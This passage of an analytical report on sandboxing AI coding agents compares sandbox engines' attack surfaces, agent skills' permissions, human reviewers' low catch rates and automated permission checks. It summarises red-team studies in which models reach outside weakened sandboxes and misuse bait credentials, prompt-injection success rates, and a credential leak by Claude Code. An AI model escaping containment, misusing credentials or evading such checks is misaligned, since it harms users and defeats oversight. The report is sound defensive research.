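|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 (0) | Current | Continuous |
| e2b | Virtual machine | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days | None |
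| microsandbox | Virtual machine | 11 | 0 | 0 | None | Updated every 1–3 months | None |
| daytona | Container | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 (4) | Current | Narrow |
| arrakis | Virtual machine | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for over 471 days | Tests written but not run |

gVisor has the lowest count of reachable features because it filters its own requests to the host and rejects some of the agent's requests outright. This has a cost, as programs that need a rejected feature will not work.

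A feature counts as reachable if the kernel passes requests for it to the code that handles them. Whether an attack would then succeed depends on the kernel's version and on other protections. Sandboxes with equal counts can also differ in risk. Both microsandbox and daytona score 11, but daytona's containers share the host's kernel, while microsandbox's virtual machines run their own. The difference matters because the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the two years, against 11 for all five engines together.

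The ranking also changes with what the researchers count. During a simple task, arrakis's engine made only 5 types of request to the host's kernel, the fewest of the five engines, while gVisor's made 33 and daytona's made 57. In a ranking by reachable features, arrakis falls from first place to last and gVisor rises from fourth to first. The request count describes normal operation, so the feature count is a closer measure of what an attacker could try. A developer could mislead customers by publishing only the more flattering figure, even if it is accurate.

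Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that a small attack surface limits which code an attacker can reach but not how many bugs that code contains. Firecracker, the engine inside e2b, is allowed to make only 55 types of request to the host's kernel, the tightest limit in the study. Yet both flaws published for it in the two years were escape-type, meaning they could let code in the sandbox affect the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov had previously assumed that Firecracker had no published escape.

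Many of the weaknesses come from the product rather than its container engine. Four of the five protections that daytona's operators cannot add are missing because of a single choice by its developers, even though the engine supports them all. The zeros in that column need some caution, because the researchers inferred from source code that operators could add the other protections and did not test whether the sandboxes would still work with them.

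Products also differ greatly in how quickly they adopt new versions of their engines. gVisor's users receive new releases directly, with no delay. In contrast, arrakis had kept one version of its engine for more than 471 days while the engine's developers put out 12 newer releases. Its users had gone without an available security fix for about 90 days, since the release of the older of two serious fixes. The version that e2b installs for self-hosting customers lacked a fix that had been out for at least 44 days. The product with the weakest isolation, daytona, was up to date. Comparing designs alone would therefore not show that a product with a strong design can reach users in an outdated version with known flaws.

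The engines' own developers usually announce a flaw on the day they release the fix, so they appear to fix most flaws in zero days. gVisor's developers release the fix first, and they announced recent flaws 165 to 458 days later. This delay protects users who update promptly, but it makes counts of published flaws harder to compare.

### Missing evidence and overall scores

Nobody had published a flaw in libkrun, the engine inside microsandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not treat this as a good result, and they leave libkrun out of that ranking. They think the most likely explanation is that nobody has looked for flaws, because they found no public fuzzing or academic study of libkrun. Developers might also have fixed flaws without announcing them. It is possible that the engine has no flaws, but they consider this improbable for any substantial program.

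They fairly call libkrun's risk "unmeasured", but they go too far in describing it as the riskiest of the five engines in this respect. An operator has good reason to want more testing before relying on libkrun, but the need for more testing doesn't make it more likely than the other engines to contain a serious flaw.

Checking only whether fuzzing tests exist can also make a sandbox look better tested than it is. The developers of Cloud Hypervisor, the engine inside arrakis, have written fuzzing tests for 18 of its components, but their automated checks only confirm that the tests compile and do not run them. An outside auditor later found a serious flaw by hand in one of those components.

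Andronchik and Lokhmakov ask four separate questions rather than combining the six measures into a single score. The questions are how hard the sandbox is to escape, what the code inside can learn about the host, whether the operator can add protections, and whether fixes arrive promptly. No product passes on all four without caveats. Operators also have different priorities, and failures on different questions need different remedies.

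Adding up a sandbox's results into a total score could mislead an operator who cares mainly about escape. Suppose, for illustration, that a clear pass earns two points, a pass with caveats earns one and a failure earns none. Microsandbox then comes first with 7 points, ahead of gVisor with 6. Microsandbox loses its only point on resistance to escape, because nobody knows how many flaws its engine contains. gVisor is the only sandbox that clearly passes on that question, so this operator would do better to look at that question alone.

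### Tools, skills and connected services

The study covers engines and leaves network egress, password handling, and other product settings to later work. These are often the easiest openings for an agent to misuse, because doing so requires no software flaw. The tools and services people connect to an agent are also part of its attack surface.

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, measured part of this by examining agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads in order to do a particular kind of task. The agent follows the instructions using whatever access it already has. Pandey and colleagues collected 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces and looked for evidence of what each could do:

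| Capability | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Run shell commands | 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Access credentials, such as passwords | 13% |

Seven in ten sampled skills had at least one capability that the researchers considered elevated, but only about one in twenty looked malicious or suspicious. A search for malicious skills would miss most of the access that users accept when they install skills. AI models inferred the capabilities by reading each skill, so the percentages describe what skills appear able to do, which may be more than they do in practice. The sample leaves out the most and least popular skills, so the figures do not describe the marketplaces as a whole.

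A skill can't give an agent access that its session lacks, so the sandbox still limits what the agent can do. But installing a skill can reduce human review within those limits. The skill's author may include a list of tools that looks like a request for permission. In at least one major agent, the list removes the confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available.

The lists are also poor guides to what a skill can do. Of the 6,061 skills whose settings the researchers could read, 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those declarations understated the skill's capabilities. In earlier systems, such as Android, developers tended to request more access than their apps needed. Those systems blocked any access a developer hadn't requested, whereas a skill's list blocks nothing. Skills on ClawHub declared tools about twice as often as those on the other marketplace, skillsmp,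 but 88% of ClawHub's declarations understated the skill's capabilities, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

A company can inspect a tool installed on its own computers and keep it at a fixed version, but Anthropic notes that a remote tool that the agent connects to can change its behaviour after someone has approved it. The agent's attack surface can therefore grow without anyone at the company changing a setting. Even a trustworthy tool may return a document that contains planted instructions.

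The attack surface also depends on where the tools run. Anthropic moved the programs that connect Claude Cowork to local services out of its virtual machine, partly because they were hard to audit inside it, so a measurement of the virtual machine alone would miss them. Narrower permissions can offset some of this exposure. For example, an agent that can only read a database can do less damage there than one that can also change it over the same connection.

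### Approved destinations

In its May 2026 account of its own products, Anthropic describes files leaving Claude Cowork's sandbox through an approved destination while the sandbox worked as designed. No measurement of the kernel or virtual machine would have predicted this failure, and neither a smaller set of kernel features nor a newer version of the engine would have helped.

Anthropic had treated its list of approved destinations as a filter on where the agent could send traffic. It now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capabilities, because the agent may be able to use every function the destination offers. A single web service may let people read pages, store files, send messages and manage accounts, and a proxy that checks only the address can only allow or block all of these functions together.

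In Manadhata and Wing's terms, an approved destination looks like one more channel, but it also gives access to methods that run on someone else's computers, which a count of the sandbox's own code leaves out. The number of approved destinations is easy to report but is a poor measure of exposure, because a sandbox with one destination that stores files for anybody may expose more than a sandbox with ten that only serve documentation.

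The product needs the destination to work, so Anthropic kept it and restricted which requests could go there. The channel remained part of the attack surface but gave access to fewer functions.

Attack surface measurement is still useful despite the incident. Engineers could in principle have listed the function through which the files left, just as Howard could have listed scripting engines from the start. But a large service offers many functions, and its owner can add more at any time, so listing them all takes much more work than listing addresses, and the list may soon be incomplete.

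Anthropic also reports that the standard components of its sandboxes held, while flaws appeared in the parts it had built around them. This is one company's experience, and Anthropic gives no figures for how often attackers tried each part. It is still a reason to be careful with the five-product study, because measurements of widely used engines may cover the best-tested parts of a sandbox and leave out the custom software where the next failure is more likely.

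### Comparing surfaces and estimating harm

A smaller attack surface is good evidence of an improvement in the clear-cut comparisons described earlier, such as when a company removes an approved destination and changes nothing else. The comparisons among the five sandbox products and between the two FTP servers are less clear-cut. In those cases, the measurements can help someone choose between different weaknesses, but they cannot establish that one system is safer overall.

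A count of reachable kernel features doesn't measure the probability of harm. Daytona has 11 and gVisor has 5, but this does not make an escape from Daytona about twice as likely. Estimating the probability would require knowing how often agents or attackers try to exploit each feature, how often they succeed and what else might stop them. The count also stays the same if an agent takes five times as many actions, even though the agent then has five times as many chances to exploit those features.

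When a company adds a sandbox and drops most approval prompts, measuring the attack surface can show that the agent can reach less, which is evidence about the blast radius. The measurement can't show the effect of losing review, because it counts methods, channels and data items, and those counts stay the same when a person stops reading commands before they run.

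## What human review catches

Whether a sandbox makes up for removing permission prompts depends partly on the share of dangerous actions that reviewers were catching. Anthropic published a direct measurement of that share in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace permission prompts as the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans.

### One dangerous command per session

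Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

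The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
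|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting a command run only if both the person and the check approved it would have stopped 943 commands in this experiment instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. This would have required a person to answer every prompt.

The gain is small partly because the testers were less likely to refuse the commands that the check missed. They refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes independence, would therefore make the combination look slightly better than it was.

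Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If it reused a handful of them across sessions, the check's 89% is based on far fewer separate judgements than 1,053, and a different handful might have produced a noticeably different figure. Another Anthropic result suggests some variation. In May 2026 the company reported that auto mode catches roughly 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than its user wanted.

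The testers and the check also judged each command independently of each other. In a real product, one usually acts first, and the order matters. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested an arrangement in which a model decides which actions a person needs to see. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group ruled on every action, and another ruled only on the 10 that a model had referred to them, including all 7 that overreached.

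The model had therefore found all of the overreach, but people still approved 46% of it, against 40% in the group that saw every action. With groups of 44 and 34 people, this difference means little, but there is no sign that removing the routine prompts made anyone stricter. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since the overreach included phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed. But about 4 in 10 people in each group, or slightly fewer, also let the assistant read private messages.

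Auto mode mostly avoids this problem because it blocks an action and leaves the agent to find another route. But the agent may still ask the user for approval, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The decision then returns to the user, who has a lower catch rate than auto mode.

### Approval fatigue

The usual explanation for a low catch rate is approval fatigue, which Anthropic says appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The experiment provides some direct evidence of it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked only about 5%, while the check's catch rate stayed flat.

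Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this fall comes from comparing different people, not from following the same person over time. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest and read least from the start. Fatigue is still the more natural explanation, and independent evidence is consistent with it. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analyses a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players improved over the first few commands, then missed more threats towards the end, although the author notes that running out of time could also explain this.

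Fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, though. Testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands at the beginning of the session, when they were fresh. This weakens a common argument for sandboxes, that people will read the few remaining prompts properly once the sandbox has removed the rest. Having fewer prompts may help a little, but nothing in the experiment suggests that people would review them well.

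Researchers had documented problems with how people respond to security prompts long before coding agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of browser warnings and security dialogues, which found that the way a warning was presented affected how people responded and that repeated exposure could reduce their attention. Studies of Android phones likewise found that users paid limited attention to permission requests and had limited understanding of them.

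Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's recommendation without looking for other evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) begins its history of the bias with Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the experience they need to step in when the machine fails. Later studies found that reliable automation makes people complacent, and that trust, workload and the system's reliability all affect how much they defer to it.

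A permission prompt is both a warning and a recommendation, since the agent is proposing to run the command. The agent is nearly always right, and people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Given this history, the direction of Anthropic's result is not surprising, but the result adds a number for one particular task.

Deference can be strong even among specialists making decisions they care about. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each analysed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended a policy. For each of four analytical choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because both options were defensible,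 this measures deference rather than error. More than half of the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

### Approvals in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the roughly 93% it reported in May. This rate alone doesn't prove that nobody reads the prompts, because if 97% of them are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The experiment is more informative because the right answer was known.

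Anthropic compares the figure with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude Code presents them for approval. The company takes the comparison as a sign that people scrutinise some kinds of request much more than others. That may be true, but people have many reasons to reject a plan that are unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design or realising that they described the task badly. Nobody has reported how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm.

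The settings that users choose are stronger evidence that people review less. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic gives 5% for rules that allow any command, and another 43% for rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

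That quarter of sessions had no permission prompts to remove. The difficult cases are the teams that still answer prompts, and an average over all users is weak evidence of how carefully a given team answers them.

A team can't infer how carefully it checks an agent's actions from how carefully it reviews code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Perhaps the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the finding is still discouraging for awareness training as a solution. The sample was not representative, and the developers were describing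 their own behaviour.

Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, found that reviewers' scrutiny varies with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. This favours human review, because an average catch rate may understate how well people catch problems when they think the stakes are high. The researchers also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a user who always clicks "approve" may just be tired. A permanent rule created while the user is tired keeps removing prompts after they have rested.

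### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's other comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, taken only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a live database. At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level the company tested.

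These percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, which is a serious problem because they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 100,000 sessions, that 63 in each contained serious unrequested harm, and that the safety systems flagged all of those. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful ones would make up 6.3% of them. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those contained more minor oddities, the harmful ones would make up only 2.4%. Both figures match the published percentages. Ruling this out requires the number of sessions in each mode and the number flagged, and Anthropic gives neither.

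Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most things but checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual review works better.

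Not every bias favours auto mode. Sessions with fewer interruptions may well be longer and contain more actions, which would give each session more chances to go wrong. A comparison per action might therefore look better for auto mode than the comparison per session. Many users in the manual group presumably had rules that let commands through unseen. The group's results show how manual mode works in practice, which is reasonable to measure, but they don't isolate the effect of a person reading a prompt.

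The flagged sessions are therefore weak evidence. They agree with the experiment, and an opposite result would have been a reason to worry, but they can't show that switching to auto mode halves serious harm.

### How far the 13.6% carries

Other studies have found much higher catch rates.

| Study | Reviewers | What they reviewed | How common the problem was | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Agent's commands | One per session | 13.6% |
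| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew basic Python | Finished code with a hidden defect | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | Everyday actions of an assistant | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| scalex.dev | Players in over 40,000 rounds of a game | Agent's commands, against the clock | About 34% of commands | 66% |

The studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the most striking difference is how often something was wrong. Players of the game knew they were looking for threats, and one in every three commands was a threat. Real users may go weeks without seeing one. Anthropic's experiment is by far the closest to real work in that respect, and its low figure is probably more accurate for routine prompts than the other three.

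A catch rate should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer can catch every threat by refusing every command. In the game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked one harmless clean-up command 45% of the time. Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers or the check refused harmless commands during the experiment. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a refusal by the check, but nobody has reported how many of those refusals were necessary.

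People also miss some kinds of danger more often than others. scalex.dev found that players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, 35% of those that reached beyond the task (for instance, to read stored passwords), and about half of those whose harm was not visible in the command itself. Anthropic's commands were "clearly dangerous", so real reviewers might catch even fewer than 13.6% of subtle ones.

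Other features of the experiment could have made the testers less careful than real users. They had no code or data of their own to lose, whereas a developer working on a company's live database has far more reason to read the prompt. How much they knew about programming is also uncertain, because the article calls them professional testers, while a chart caption from it, reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, calls them developers. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and they answered prompts for only one session, while real users do so for months.

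The 13.6% covers only permission prompts. Nobody seems to have measured how many dangerous actions people catch by reviewing plans or by interrupting an agent at work, which is how experienced users tend to supervise. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people review finished code. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent that sometimes produced a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 failures with a rating, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Better programmers did better, but experience with AI agents made no visible difference.

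A visible failure made reviewers more alert, though apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had openly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern is real, rare failures will do little to keep reviewers alert.

Heavy users can no longer realistically read all their agents' output afterwards. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to do so. By August 2026, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked.

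Finally, Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made the product the default. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which helps, but Anthropic has not published the commands or a full protocol with the figures. Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment independently. Willison agrees that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely, but he speaks as an experienced user, and his agreement doesn't replace a second experiment. He also points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

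My own discount for all this would be moderate.

Even if the true catch rate were three times as high, reviewers would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands they were shown.

### What a sandbox has to make up for

The experiment compares people with an automated check, but when developers offer safeguards in exchange for less human review, they usually start with a sandbox. The check's 89% doesn't measure how well a sandbox performs. A check assesses whether a command looks dangerous, while a sandbox blocks whatever crosses its limits and permits everything else, however harmful. Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, accordingly recommended using the check inside an isolated environment.

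The testers' catch rate is still useful because it indicates how much protection a team loses by removing the prompts. Suppose a team replaces its prompts with a sandbox and the average damage per failure stays the same. The table gives the share of dangerous actions the sandbox must stop to keep total harm from rising, for three of the catch rates above and three levels of agent activity.

| Share that reviewers caught | Same activity | Twice the activity | Five times the activity |
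|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 5% | 53% | 81% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 14% | 57% | 83% |
| 60% (Yan's participants) | 60% | 80% | 92% |

If the agents do no more than before, the share of dangerous actions a sandbox must stop to keep total risk from rising depends almost entirely on how many the reviewers caught. A sandbox that replaces inattentive reviewers then has to stop only a few. If the agents do five times as much, it must stop more than 80%, even if the reviewers caught almost nothing. Poor human review is therefore good evidence that removing it adds little risk per action, but not that total risk stays the same.

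It is unclear how much more agents do when people review them less. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more finished code changes. To let through no more dangerous attempts than reviewers who catch 13.6%, a sandbox would have to stop 31% of them if attempts rose by 25%, and 90% if there were nine times as many. Neither reported figure measures the number of actions, so the share the sandbox must stop could be almost anywhere between 31% and 90%.

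The calculation also treats all dangerous actions alike, although a sandbox stops only some kinds. If the 143 commands that testers refused all reached outside the project folder, a sandbox might have stopped every one, and the testers would have added no protection. The sandbox would have stopped none of the commands if they damaged files inside the folder. Anthropic doesn't break its results down by where the commands acted.

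Nobody seems to have published a trial of sandboxed agents with and without human approval, which would measure directly what review catches. The closest evidence is OpenAI's account of replacing human approval at the edge of the sandbox with an automated check. Trębacz and colleagues report that the check approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, and refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped. They don't report how many of those cases a person would have refused. Agreement with users is also a weak standard for safety if users approve nearly everything. Trębacz and colleagues write that the check catches many actions that "humans would want stopped", but people can fail to stop such actions when they review them. Anthropic's testers presumably wanted the dangerous commands stopped, yet approved 86% of them.

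Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The engineer at Gusto does this, and so does one at the self-driving company Nuro when the agent's work goes to colleagues. Someone who has switched to manual approval for a dangerous job is probably more alert than a tester on a fiftieth routine prompt, but no study has measured what share of problems such reviewers catch.

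## Red-team tests of contained agents

Reviewers and automated checks matter only when an agent attempts something dangerous, which happens too rarely in ordinary work to study quickly. Developers therefore use red teams, people or programs that attack a system with its owner's consent to find its failures.

Red-teamers test whether a sandboxed agent could leave the sandbox, whether it would try to leave unprompted, and whether an outsider could turn it against its user. The results can differ widely. An agent may be able to leave most sandboxes but almost never try, and one that respects every limit may still follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page.

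In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, a 2026 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues found that models can identify and exploit weaknesses that testers add to a sandbox. When a sandbox has such a weakness, containment depends partly on the agent's tendency not to exploit it.

### Whether an agent tries to leave

Anthropic uses a test called Siren to measure agents' tendency to escape their sandboxes. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that sandboxes sometimes have flaws that are hard to anticipate. Siren therefore gives agents routine tasks in sandboxes that the testers have deliberately weakened, where something outside the sandbox would help the agent finish the task.

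*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines. The testers give the agent an ordinary software development or maintenance task and place bait just outside the sandbox, such as a credential, a file or an imitation internet service. They never tell the agent that it is allowed to leave, but they add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Combining these elements produces more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same test. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the weakened sandboxes run inside a hardened one, which protects real systems.

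Anthropic ran six of its models through Siren without the safeguards that come with its products. It distinguishes three levels of outcome:

- The agent reaches outside, meaning that it accesses or tries to access something beyond the boundary.
- The agent uses what it found there.
- The agent uses it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows, which Anthropic calls misaligned use.

Suppose an agent needs a password to finish its task. Listing the contents of a folder outside the sandbox counts as reaching outside. If the agent then logs in with a colleague's password from that folder, it counts as misaligned use unless something in the task suggests that this is allowed.

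The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. In a set of 1,700 scenarios, that is about 440 cases of misaligned use for Mythos 5 and 10 to 27 for each of the newest models.

The newest models may have improved mostly in what they do after reaching outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 misused what it found there in 25.8% of scenarios, so it must have reached outside in at least that many. Some of the newest models may reach outside about as often. When the newest models did reach outside, about 2% to 8% of cases ended in misaligned use.

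A separate Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios showed a similar pattern. Faisal reports that Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of the scenarios, compared with about 5% for Sonnet 5.5 and just over 3% each for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

One of the two main Siren figures depends on recording that an agent touched something outside the sandbox, which is fairly mechanical. The other depends on deciding that no reasonable reading of the task allowed an action, which takes more judgement. A grader can also overlook cases. AISI treats its own counts of models cheating in tests as lower bounds because the model it uses to detect cheating may miss some.

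Siren also measures only what happens at the sandbox boundary, so it would miss an agent that stayed inside and ruined the project folder. A sandbox does least to prevent this kind of harm.

### What happens when the rules are stated

Anthropic then changed the instructions and the tools it gave the agents, and measured how often they still reached outside.

| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
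|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure | A change of at most 6 percentage points |
| Remove text that grants broad authority over the machine or asks for a thorough search | Down 23 to 26 points in five of the six models |
| Name the type of sandbox and state six rules about its limits | Down 68% to 96%, relative to each model's starting rate |
| Give the agent a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox | Down 7 to 33 points |
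| Combine the stated rules, the reporting tool and auto mode | Only 0% to 3.7% of scenarios remain |

The wording of the instructions mattered much more than the pressure. An agent with broad authority over a machine and orders to search thoroughly can plausibly conclude that the next folder is part of the job. Misunderstanding therefore probably explains some of the 21% to 32%, and a developer can easily reduce it by stating the limits. One of the six rules was to stop and say so when a task needs something the agent was not given. When the rules were stated, the newest models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer.

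With all three measures in place, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5, or one or two scenarios. However, O'Rahilly and Kaviani also used Siren to tune auto mode. If they used the same scenarios for tuning and for the final measurement, the combined result makes the measures look somewhat more effective than they are.

Siren can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules do more than any sandbox barrier, because the testers had weakened every barrier before testing the agents. According to 杨, Anthropic says that these measures do not replace configuring a sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws. Rules also work only on an agent inclined to follow them, and an attacker who plants instructions is trying to change that inclination.

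Anthropic warns against reading any of these rates as real-world frequencies. A misaligned use rate of 1% doesn't mean that one in a hundred real sessions involves misaligned use, since most real sessions don't combine a broken sandbox with bait outside it.

### Whether an outsider can turn the agent

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to measure prompt injection in Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex, using the versions available in July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times, making 720 attempts. An attack succeeded if it led the agent to do something that would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as leaking sensitive data or enabling financial fraud. Anthropic published the attack success rates in the August announcement that made auto mode the default:

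| Product and models | With an automated check | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zero is a good result for the Claude models, but it is almost no evidence about auto mode, because very few attempts succeeded even without the check. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts without it, a rate of 0.09% means about two successes in 2,160. The Codex figures are more informative about automated checks in general, because the success rate without the check was high enough to show a clear drop, which was about 69%.

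The result is also limited because Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the table. A serious attacker would tune attacks on the model currently in use, and the test doesn't show how often those would succeed. The comparison between companies is fairer than it might look, since attacks tuned on one Claude model should, if anything, work better on its successors than on a rival's model.

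The comparison between the two companies' products has other limitations. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest level of reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at one setting described as "high". Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in the companies' own browser tools, so Anthropic describes the results as measuring the underlying models rather than a full set of safeguards. OpenAI had also released a new version of its check shortly before the announcement.

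Persistence helps an attacker considerably. Anthropic reported in its May account of its sandboxes that, on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. Littlewood and colleagues wanted to describe security as a function of the attacker's effort, and these results are two points on such a curve, with effort measured in attempts.

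If the attempts were independent and each had exactly a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 9.5% of the time, since 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095. The reported figure is lower, possibly because of rounding: a true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% but give about 5.4% over 100 attempts. Or a few targets may be easy while most resist every attempt, so that repetition helps the attacker less than the formula predicts. In either case, a company that publishes only the single-attempt figure understates the risk from an attacker who makes 100 attempts by a factor of about fifty.

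Both tests planted their instructions in material the agent read. An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 had a very different result because the attacker went through the user. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious task that looked routine, and the agent leaked credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic's safeguards in the model are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, and here the request came from the user. The company argues that only limits on file access and egress could have prevented the theft. The exercise repeated a single prompt, so its 96% success rate is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general, but the result is a strong argument for having a sandbox at all.

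### Apollo's retest of the automated check

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode more directly. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and measured how many the check missed. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and a broad set of other failures. The check had to catch them regardless of why the agent misbehaved.

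Apollo first gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations. Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

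Anthropic also reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this figure combines new attacks with ones it had already seen. If the miss rate for new attacks alone also started at 12%, it would have fallen to roughly 8%. Of 1,000 new attacks, the old check would miss 120. The new check would still miss 60 of those, plus about 18 of the 880 that the old check caught, for a total of about 78. The improvement therefore seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks.

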